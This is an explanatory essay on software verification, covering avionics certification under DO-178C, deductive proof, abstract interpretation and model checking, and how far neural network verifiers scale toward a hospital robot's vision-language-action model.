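The published rates can't replace these tests. They come mostly from simulated tabletop tasks and from openly available models fine-tuned on a few tasks, and models with similar success rates gave very different results. More varied training data might weaken the link between objects and places, as Grant and colleagues expect, but they have not tested this on newer models such as π0.7. The engineer would have to test the hospital's own model, and test it again whenever someone retrained it.

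## How aircraft software is proved correct

The hospital can judge its VLA only by trials, but the motor software underneath can meet a stricter standard, which is most developed in aviation. A regulator certifies an aircraft or part, including its software, after accepting submitted evidence that it meets its safety requirements. Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a document published in late 2011.

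The approach has a good safety record. Moy and Ledinot (2013) report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that nobody had attributed a fatality to software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the certification standard, appeared in 1992. The approach is also expensive, because a project can spend up to seven times more on verification than on its other development activities.

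### Assurance levels and traceability

Before anyone writes code, engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify the effects. The worst effect to which a piece of software could contribute sets its assurance level:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statements and decisions |
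| C | Major | Statements |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | No safety effect | None |

The level depends on how the aircraft uses the software. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a system that recognises which lights are connected to it. The system would need level D for cabin lighting but level A for emergency lighting. A higher level requires the developers to produce more evidence and to have more of it checked by people who did not write the code, but it does not quantify the chance of a bug.

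The developers then write requirements in levels. For example, an aircraft's elevator (the surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down) might have this chain:

1. System requirement: the elevator must not move fast enough to damage the tail.
2. High-level software requirement: the elevator command changes by at most 25 degrees per second.
3. Low-level requirement: in each cycle of 20 milliseconds, the function LIMIT outputs a value within 0.5 degrees of its previous output.
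4. Source code for LIMIT.
5. Machine code that runs on the aircraft's computer.

Traceability means that an inspector can follow the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions. The inspector can start from any requirement and check that code and a test exist for it, or start from any line of code and look for the requirement that explains it. If LIMIT contained a branch that switched the limit off for demonstrations, and no requirement mentioned demonstrations, the developers would have to remove the branch or justify it.

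### Tests and coverage

Regulators accept most flight software based on reviews and tests. Developers derive the tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran, which is called structural coverage. If the tests never run a line, the tests or the requirements are incomplete, or the line should not be there.

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement. Decision coverage also requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own.

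Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers (panels that reduce the wing's lift after landing) when it is on the ground and either the throttle is idle or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. These tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | On ground | Throttle idle | Reverse selected | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | up |
| 2 | no | yes | no | down |
| 3 | yes | no | no | down |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | up |

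Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the aircraft is on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the throttle, and tests 3 and 4 only in reverse thrust. The first two tests alone would achieve decision coverage. But if a programmer had written "reverse not selected" by mistake, both would still pass, while test 3 would fail because the spoilers would rise. MC/DC typically takes one more test than there are conditions, so a decision with ten conditions needs about 11 tests instead of all 1,024 combinations.

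### Proving a rate limiter

A supplement to DO-178C called DO-333 lets developers replace some of these tests with formal proof. LIMIT is simple enough to prove by hand. Let p be its previous output, u the new command and d the limit, here 0.5 degrees. The new output y follows three rules:

- If u > p + d, then y = p + d.
- If u < p − d, then y = p − d.
- Otherwise, y = u.

The claim is that y never differs from p by more than d. Under the first rule, y − p is d, and under the second it is −d. Under the third, y equals u, which lies between p − d and p + d, so y − p lies between −d and d. Every number u falls under one of the three rules, so the claim holds for every u.

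The argument assumes only that u is a number, so it holds whether the command comes from a pilot, a broken sensor or a neural network. It also holds in every cycle, so in 50 cycles, or one second, the output moves by at most 25 degrees, which meets the high-level requirement.

The assumption about u matters even here. Computers usually store such values in a format that includes NaN ("not a number"), a special value that can result from dividing zero by zero. Any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another value is false. If u is NaN, a program that follows the three rules in order will therefore reach the last one and output NaN. The engineers must either prove that u is never NaN or add a rule for it, such as repeating p. They must also allow for rounding, which can make the computed value of p + d slightly larger than the exact value.

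### Deductive proof at Airbus

The argument about LIMIT is a small deductive proof. To prove real code correct in this way, an engineer writes a contract for each function, with a precondition (what must be true of the inputs) and a postcondition (what will then be true of the outputs). A tool works out from the code which logical formulas must hold for the contract to be correct, and a theorem prover tries to prove them.

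Airbus calls its version unit proof, because it replaces the testing of individual units of code. Its engineers write the low-level requirements as contracts and give them to a proof tool with the C code, one function at a time. Moy and Ledinot report that Airbus has replaced some tests this way for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. The engineers also examine the compiler's output, since a property proved for the source code may not hold for the compiled code. They still use tests for timing, for hardware and for checking that the units work together, because the high-level requirements are in ordinary language. Even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because the tool can repeat the proofs automatically after a change.

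Measuring structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which does not run the code. DO-333 asks for other checks instead:

- The developers must prove every requirement and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
- The requirements must determine the output for every input. "Within d of the previous output" fails this check, because a function that ignored the pilot and never moved the elevator would satisfy it. A complete requirement would add that y equals u when u is within d of p, and otherwise moves by d towards u.
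- The developers must show that outputs depend only on the inputs named in the design.
- Reviewers must search by hand for code that matches no requirement. Moy and Ledinot explain that no practical tool can find all of it.

### Abstract interpretation and Astrée

Abstract interpretation needs fewer hand-written contracts. An analyser runs the program on ranges that are certain to include every possible value, rather than on particular values. If a sensor reading s lies between 0 and 100 and the program computes s / (s + 1), the divisor lies between 1 and 101, so this division is never by zero.

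The method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, but it can be imprecise. The analyser concludes from the two ranges alone that the quotient lies between 0 and 100, although it is always below 1. If a quotient above 2 would make the program fail, the analyser would raise a false alarm.

Ranges can also bound a variable in a loop that runs for the whole flight. Suppose each cycle replaces x with 0.5x + s, where s now lies between −1 and 1. If x starts between −2 and 2, then 0.5x lies between −1 and 1, so the new x is again between −2 and 2. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

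Many control programs contain filters whose values can't be bounded by tracking a simple range for each variable. For example, a filter might compute each new value as 1.2 times the last value minus 0.5 times the one before. The actual values shrink towards zero. But if the analyser uses only the range −1 to 1 for both earlier values, it computes a range of −1.7 to 1.7 for the new one, and this range grows every cycle. Astrée, the best-known analyser in aviation, has a dedicated method for such filters. In *Astrée*, an account from Airbus, Delmas and Souyris explain that an analyser precise enough for industry has to suit a whole family of programs and let users tune it to each one.

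AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, reports that in 2003 the tool proved that the primary flight-control software of an Airbus model had no runtime errors. The software had 132,000 lines of C, and the analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. A runtime error is an operation, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array, after which the C language does not define what the program does. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, write that engineers must reduce the false alarms to zero, because any remaining alarm could be a real error.

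This is an impressive result about a narrow property. A program that always commanded a dive could be free of runtime errors too.

In an experiment that Moy and Ledinot describe, Dassault-Aviation combined abstract interpretation and deductive proof on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The software units averaged about 50,000 lines of C. The engineers stated a few hundred assertions, 90% of them simple ranges. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took a specialist about a month and then saved about a month of work on every release.

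### Model checking

Model checking, the method researchers used on the Care-O-bot, suits software that switches between modes. A tool starts from the initial state of a model of the software and follows every possible event until it finds no new states. If a state violates the requirement, the tool returns the sequence of events that led to it.

In the NASA-funded report *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. In a much simpler two-channel system, one channel steers while the other stands by, and a button swaps them. Each channel changes its own status when it receives the button's message. Exactly one channel must be active at all times.

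A model checker would start with the left channel active and try every event, including a lost message. If the message reaches only the left channel, both channels end up on standby and nothing guides the aircraft. An engineer could easily forget to test this case, but the model checker will find it if the model allows messages to get lost.

The main limit on model checking is the number of states. A model with 40 on/off variables can have about a trillion states, and numerical values such as altitude add many more. Modern tools avoid listing the states one by one, but they can still run out of time or memory. In *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010) automatically translated engineers' existing design models for model checkers and theorem provers in three industrial systems.

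### Collision avoidance with ACAS X

ACAS X, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its developers described how aircraft tend to move, assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts, and had an optimisation algorithm calculate large tables of scores for each possible advisory, rather than writing the advice as rules. The tables resemble a trained network in that nobody chose the individual numbers.

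In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues verified part of this logic without having to explain the tables. They worked out the geometric conditions under which an advisory is safe, proved those conditions correct with a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and compared them with the advice in the tables.

In a simplified example of the calculation, two aircraft approach each other in level flight at the same altitude, and the system issues an advisory for one pilot to climb at 25 feet per second. The aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared, a quarter of gravity, so it reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It gains another 61 feet in the next 2.4 seconds. If the goal is a vertical gap of at least 100 feet whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, the advisory is safe when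 at least 5.6 seconds remain before they come that close. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, at least 10.6 seconds must remain.

The calculation covers every closing speed and starting distance that leaves enough time, but it assumes the other aircraft stays level. If the other aircraft started climbing at the same rate at the same moment, the two would gain no vertical separation. Jeannin and colleagues also assumed the other aircraft keeps a steady course.

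They found situations in which the version of ACAS X they examined gave advice that conflicted with their theorem. A conflict did not mean that a collision would follow, since later advice could correct earlier advice, but it told the developers where to look. (Researchers have since trained small neural networks to imitate the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones.)

### What the proofs rely on

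These cases use different mathematics, but they depend on the same conditions.

A proof requires a written specification of what the software must do. LIMIT's output, for example, must stay within d of its previous output, and the two-channel system must have exactly one active channel. Astrée's users have to specify very little, because the C language already defines what counts as a runtime error. But a specification can be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software pushed the nose down as designed, in response to a faulty sensor. Moy and Ledinot had already observed that errors in software in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

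**A program can be analysed in parts.** Suppose a second function receives LIMIT's output y and moves it to the nearest value between −20 and 20 degrees, and LIMIT takes p from this final output. Since p is already in that range, the second function never moves y further from p. The final output therefore changes by at most d, and an engineer can prove this from LIMIT's contract without reading its code. Large proofs combine many such steps. A trained network can also be divided into layers and neurons, but nobody has written contracts for them, and each neuron may contribute to many unrelated behaviours.

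The proofs relied on a **model of the environment**, which assumed a range for sensor readings, that messages could be lost, and a path for another aircraft. If something happened that the model excluded, the proof would no longer apply, just as the proof for the robot arm's joint would not apply if a gear slipped.

**Certification requires a trace from every part to a requirement.** A proof doesn't need the trace, because a theorem about LIMIT is true whether or not anyone recorded why LIMIT exists. But a proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, so reviewers use the trace to look for behaviour that nobody asked for. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret a network's weights, which makes the weights hard to link to requirements. Structural coverage does not help either, because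 a single input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage.

### Cheaper proofs

Until recently, the cost of expert labour made proof too expensive for most software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's hardware). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

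AI has changed this very quickly. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones, so it doesn't matter how often the model makes mistakes. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

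According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the libraries already had small test programs that feed them random data to try to make them crash. The team turned 239 of these tests into theorems, each stating that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

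The comparison with seL4 is inexact, because the seL4 team proved that a kernel does what its specification says, while most of Claude's theorems show only that programs do not crash. But the cost of proof has clearly fallen, including for harder properties. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, in about 6.5 million lines of proof.

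Making proofs easier to write helps most with the second condition, because AI agents can now work out the many intermediate facts that connect the parts of a large program. The specification still needs human judgement. Anthropic's team could build its theorems from existing tests because everyone agrees that a program should not crash. Chaudhuri and colleagues used an AI agent under human guidance to write their specifications, and the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust, three times the length of seL4's C code. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, likewise say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models.

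The model of the environment remains just as important. Anthropic's proofs assume a particular memory budget and particular behaviour from the processor and Linux. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with machine-checked proofs. The proved code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs outside it. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends that people name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust, instead of calling software "formally verified".

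Making proofs easier to produce would not supply the missing traces either. The program that runs the hospital's VLA is ordinary code, mostly loops that multiply and add, and Claude could perhaps prove that no camera image can crash it. But the program treats the weights as data, so the same proof would hold for a VLA whose weights made it always bring potassium chloride.

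## How neural networks are verified, and how far that scales

To rule out such a VLA, a proof would have to cover the weights as well as the code that multiplies them. Programs called neural network verifiers attempt this. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, state the usual form of the problem. Given a network f, a set of inputs D and a set of safe outputs S, show that

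for every x in D, f(x) is in S.

A verifier normally searches for a counterexample, which is an x in D whose output lies outside S. If it finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network on x. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. A complete verifier always reaches one of these results given enough time, while an incomplete one may stop without an answer.

Researchers most often check robustness. For this property, D contains every image that differs from a given photo by at most a small amount ε in each pixel value, and S contains the outputs that assign the photo's original label. Other properties fit the same form. Bollig mentions fairness, which requires that sensitive personal features not affect a network's decisions about credit or jobs.

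### Bounds and splitting

A network with one input, two ReLU units and one output is enough to show the basic method:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1.5. The simplest approach passes ranges through the network, as abstract interpretation does for ordinary programs. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output is safe, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on x. For y to reach 2, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

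Splitting the problem at x = 0 solves this. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is between 0 and 1, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the property.

A ReLU unit is undecided if its input can be negative or positive, so that the unit may be off or on. A network with n undecided units has up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units, and in the worst case a verifier has to check all of them.

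Usually far fewer combinations can occur. In the example, no x switches both units on, and a single split settled both. How many can occur depends heavily on the number of inputs. If a layer has 100 units and the network has two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With 100 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰) can occur.

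### NP-completeness

No known method avoids this growth for every network, and there is good reason to think none exists. For a ReLU network with rational weights, where linear inequalities describe both a set D of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, deciding whether some x in D produces an unsafe output is NP-complete. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that this is true even in simple cases. Proving the property, which means showing that no such x exists, is therefore coNP-complete.

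The problem is in NP because a list of which units are on and off is easy to check. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, so a standard algorithm can quickly find out whether any input in D matches the list and gives an unsafe output.

Verifying a ReLU network is as hard as any problem in NP because a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(B − A − C) then outputs 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true. The inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so the network includes a term for each input, such as ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1), that is zero when the input is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that quickly verified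 every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

This result is about the worst case and does not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest that includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. (Random puzzles of this size are also easy for ordinary puzzle-solving programs.)

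### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early verifier is Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It is an SMT solver, a type of program that combines a search through logical cases with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, then repairs the pairs that do not match the ReLU function. It splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only if the repairs keep failing.

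Katz and colleagues tested it on the networks that imitate the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. There are 45 of these networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLU units in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. The inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. Each of the five outputs is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property is that the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone.

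Researchers now use ten such properties, four of them on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the property held in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. PyRAT, a French verifier, needed less than three seconds for many of the proofs.

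### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Most of this speed comes from better bounds. Linear bound propagation encloses each undecided ReLU between two straight lines instead of a fixed range. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. In the example above, l is −1 and u is 1, so h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, x cancels and y is at most 1. The lines keep track of x, so they prove the property without any splitting.

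Splitting is still necessary for other functions. Suppose that

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

with x again between −1 and 1. The largest value of y is 0.5, at x = 0.5. Linear bounds give

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5),

and the best choice of slope, α = 0.25, proves only that y is at most 0.75. If the safety limit is 0.6, the verifier has to split the first unit. When that unit is off, x is at most 0, both terms are zero and so is y. When it is on, the first term is exactly x, and choosing α = 0.5 gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both cases are below 0.6.

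In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases it has proved safe and splits the rest again. The leading program, α,β-CROWN from the University of Illinois and several other universities, optimises the slopes automatically and uses graphics processors for speed.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in the 2026 contest, shows how much the splitting contributes. It uses the same kind of linear bounds but no branch and bound, and it proved only 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties.

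### Set-based reachability

Another group of verifiers computes the reachable set, which is all the outputs that can arise from D, and checks whether it lies inside S. Computing the exact reachable set can take a great deal of computation, so many verifiers use a slightly larger set with a simple shape. One such shape is the zonotope, which represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1.

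In the first example, ReLU(x) always lies within 0.25 of x/2 + 0.25. The two units are therefore

h₁ = x/2 + 0.25 + 0.25a and h₂ = −x/2 + 0.25 + 0.25b,

where a and b are new unknowns between −1 and 1. In the sum, the two x terms cancel and leave a range of 0 to 1, the same answer as with linear bounds.

NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can also compute exact sets, which lets it find every input that breaks the property instead of a single counterexample. An engineer could use this to find which combinations of speed and distance cause bad advice.

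### What verifiers can handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, the contest that includes the 3-SAT networks, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run them all on rented computers of equal cost. Verifiers earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verifiers, and the 2026 edition ranked 13. α,β-CROWN won both times. The table gives its 2026 results, where "solved" means it proved the property or found a counterexample within the time limit.

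| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

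The field is improving. On the CIFAR-100 classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026, though the two years may have used different images. The designers of the CIFAR-100 and vision-transformer problems left out images that a basic method could already verify, so the share of problems solved is not the share of all images that can be verified.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

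Size alone evidently does not determine how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG16 problem and failed on more than a third of the transformer problems.

The lattice networks are easy to verify partly because they have only two inputs. A verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into small pieces and check each one, however many parameters the network has. For a network with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of each input once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

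The size of the input region also affects how hard a property is to prove. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most units fixed as on or off. The drone problems involve a tiny network, but the proof has to cover a wide range of the drone's possible states. PyRAT and NNV, which came third and fifth overall, proved none of the 68 true properties in the drone set.

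Training can also make a network easier to verify. In certified training, the loss includes bounds like the ones a verifier computes, so the network learns weights that keep those bounds tight. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, trained in this way:

| Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy | Accuracy with proof | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
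|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

"Accuracy with proof" is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label. The second network has to withstand changes four times as large, but fewer of its problems remained unsettled, probably because its developers trained it for those larger changes. That training lowered its ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Across six networks of this kind, 2,994 of 60,000 checks reached the time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total.

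### Why attention is harder to bound

The vision transformers in the contest are simplified versions of an already small design. Kaulen and colleagues explain that they have only two or three layers and three attention heads because transformers are so hard to verify. Each colour value may change by at most 1/255, which no person would notice. The networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

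The designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers. Layer normalisation divides each vector by a measure of how spread out its numbers are, so the divisor changes with the input. The replacement is linear because its divisors stay fixed after training.

An attention step is harder to bound than a ReLU layer because it multiplies activations that vary with the input by each other, rather than by fixed weights. It multiplies activations together to get scores, converts the scores into proportions using exponentials and a division, and uses those proportions to take a weighted average of other activations.

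Suppose a step mixes two tokens in proportions p and 1 − p, where p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and both tokens have the value 1. The result is always 1. But a verifier that bounds each part separately gets a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for each and 0.6 to 1.4 for the sum. A verifier that tracks p through both parts can cancel it here because the tokens' values are fixed. In a real network these values also change with the input, so p does not cancel exactly.

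Splitting also helps less with a product of two changing numbers than with a ReLU, which becomes exactly linear after one split. Halving both numbers' ranges shrinks the gap between the product's best linear bounds to a quarter, but turns one case into four. The product stays curved however narrow the ranges become, so the gap never reaches zero, and the verifier can succeed only if the property holds with some margin.

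### Exact numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, but computers round their results. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always increases with x. In the usual 32-bit format, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, but SoftSign of about 15.000003 is slightly lower, at 0.93749994. A proof that relied on the function never decreasing would be valid in exact arithmetic but would not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

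Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. Some AI chips use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds to 1, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and adding this to 1 rounds to 1.0078. Different chips and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs. Kaulen and colleagues found this in the 2025 contest, where some counterexamples broke the property on one computer but not on another.

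A property that holds with a comfortable margin will usually still hold despite rounding. In the first example, y never exceeds 1, so rounding will not bring it near the limit of 1.5. If the limit were exactly 1, any rounding upwards would break the property. A rigorous proof therefore needs a bound on the network's total rounding error, and the verifier must also allow for rounding in its own calculations, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs about networks.

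One remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, using the same kinds of tools as for other C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of them, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Current methods can handle either fairly large networks in idealised arithmetic or very small networks in the arithmetic that computers actually use.

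### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer. An unfinished program gave the most, 955, and its author found a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 wrong answers, and the winner gave one. These totals include false counterexamples, which are harmless if someone checks them by running the network. A false proof is more dangerous because it comes with no input to test, so exposing it requires finding a counterexample that the verifier missed.

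The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance, so they can identify a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample to the same property. On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had already removed most of the images for which a counterexample exists, so a program that always answered "proved" would probably have got the same score as ACT, though ACT may still be better at this task. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other networks.

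Results from the 2025 contest show how badly sampling can fail as a substitute for proof. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs a network can produce, then treats the range it finds as the full range. Its author describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited it with 795 proofs on 1,080 properties of sentence classifiers. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 of those properties, so at most 433 can be true, and at least 362 of the 795 proofs were false. After the organisers allowed for small rounding differences when checking counterexamples, the number of SobolBox answers counted as wrong across the main part of the contest rose from 55 to 437.

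A better safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. In the first example, the proof would be the split at x = 0 and the ranges in each half, and the checker would only need to redo the arithmetic. Elboher and colleagues warn that such proofs can become enormous, because they record every split and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

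Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property for a smaller network, then proving that the smaller network can produce every output the original can. For example, if one unit's output always lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another's between 0.42 and 0.5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 3 and adds the results, the smaller network can replace both units with "some number between 2.06 and 2.5". Because this range includes every value the original units can contribute, a property proved for the smaller network also holds for the original. Elboher and colleagues had not yet built and tested the full system when they published the idea. The organisers of VNN-COMP want to require checkable proofs eventually.

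### Whether better engineering is enough

One could argue that all these limits are temporary. Some ACAS Xu problems once took days to solve, and now every one takes less than two minutes. Engineers have solved large logic puzzles despite NP-completeness. AI is also making verifiers much quicker to build. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, was only slightly behind α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code in two months.

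This objection is largely right for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. An engineer trying to prove an input-output property of a network like those in ACAS Xu can reasonably expect to succeed today.

The robot policy π0.7 has about 65,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the contest's vision transformers. If the largest transformer that verifiers can handle doubled in size every year, closing that gap would take 16 years, although AI tools might speed this up. The NeuralSAT team has already started work on verifying large GPT models.

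The main technical difficulty is that errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer, and faster computers would not change that. If the bounds doubled in width at each of the 18 layers in π0.5's action expert, an initial uncertainty of 0.001 would grow to about 260 in one of the expert's ten runs per chunk. Splitting could tighten the bounds, but with thousands of inputs and undecided units there would be too many cases to check. The doubling is an assumption, and nobody has shown that every large network behaves this way. A policy trained to keep its bounds tight might be much easier to verify, though the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it could be less capable.

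So the limit is partly an engineering problem and partly depends on which networks people choose to build. But even a perfect verifier would prove something about only one run of the network. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert* that such verifiers analyze the network in isolation, whereas a controller's effects depend on how the world responds to each command. For the hospital's robot, someone would also have to specify which camera images belong in D and which movements belong in S.

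## Stating the property and modelling the world

Even if the hospital had a verifier that could settle any question about any network in a second, the engineers would still have to write down D and S before using it on the VLA. The requirements "do not hit a person" and "bring the right medicine" don't specify what D and S should be. The engineers would also have to describe how the store room changes when the arm moves, and more computing power would not help with either task.

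### Properties of the world

A rule about the VLA's movements alone can't express "bring the saline", because the right movement changes whenever someone moves the bags. A rule that also covered the camera images would have to identify the right bag in every image, and that bag is as hard to define as the dog in Bollig's example.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) distinguishes input-output specifications, which limit what a system may output for a given input, from input-outcome specifications, which limit what happens in the world as a result. The hospital needs the second kind because it cares about outcomes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) also notes that engineers express requirements such as collision avoidance in terms of objects, distances and time, not pixels or a network's internal features.

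Even an outcome must be defined carefully. A nurse can walk into a stationary robot arm, so no controller could satisfy a rule against all contact. A controller could ensure that the arm is not moving at the moment of any contact, but proving this requires an assumption about the environment, namely a limit on how fast people move.

"The right medicine" is harder to define. It could mean the bag whose barcode matches the order. That definition is precise, and a scanner can check it, but it gives the wrong answer if the pharmacy put the wrong barcode on the bag. It could also mean the medicine the nurse intended, or the one the patient needs. These definitions are closer to what the hospital wants, but nobody knows how to write either as a formula.

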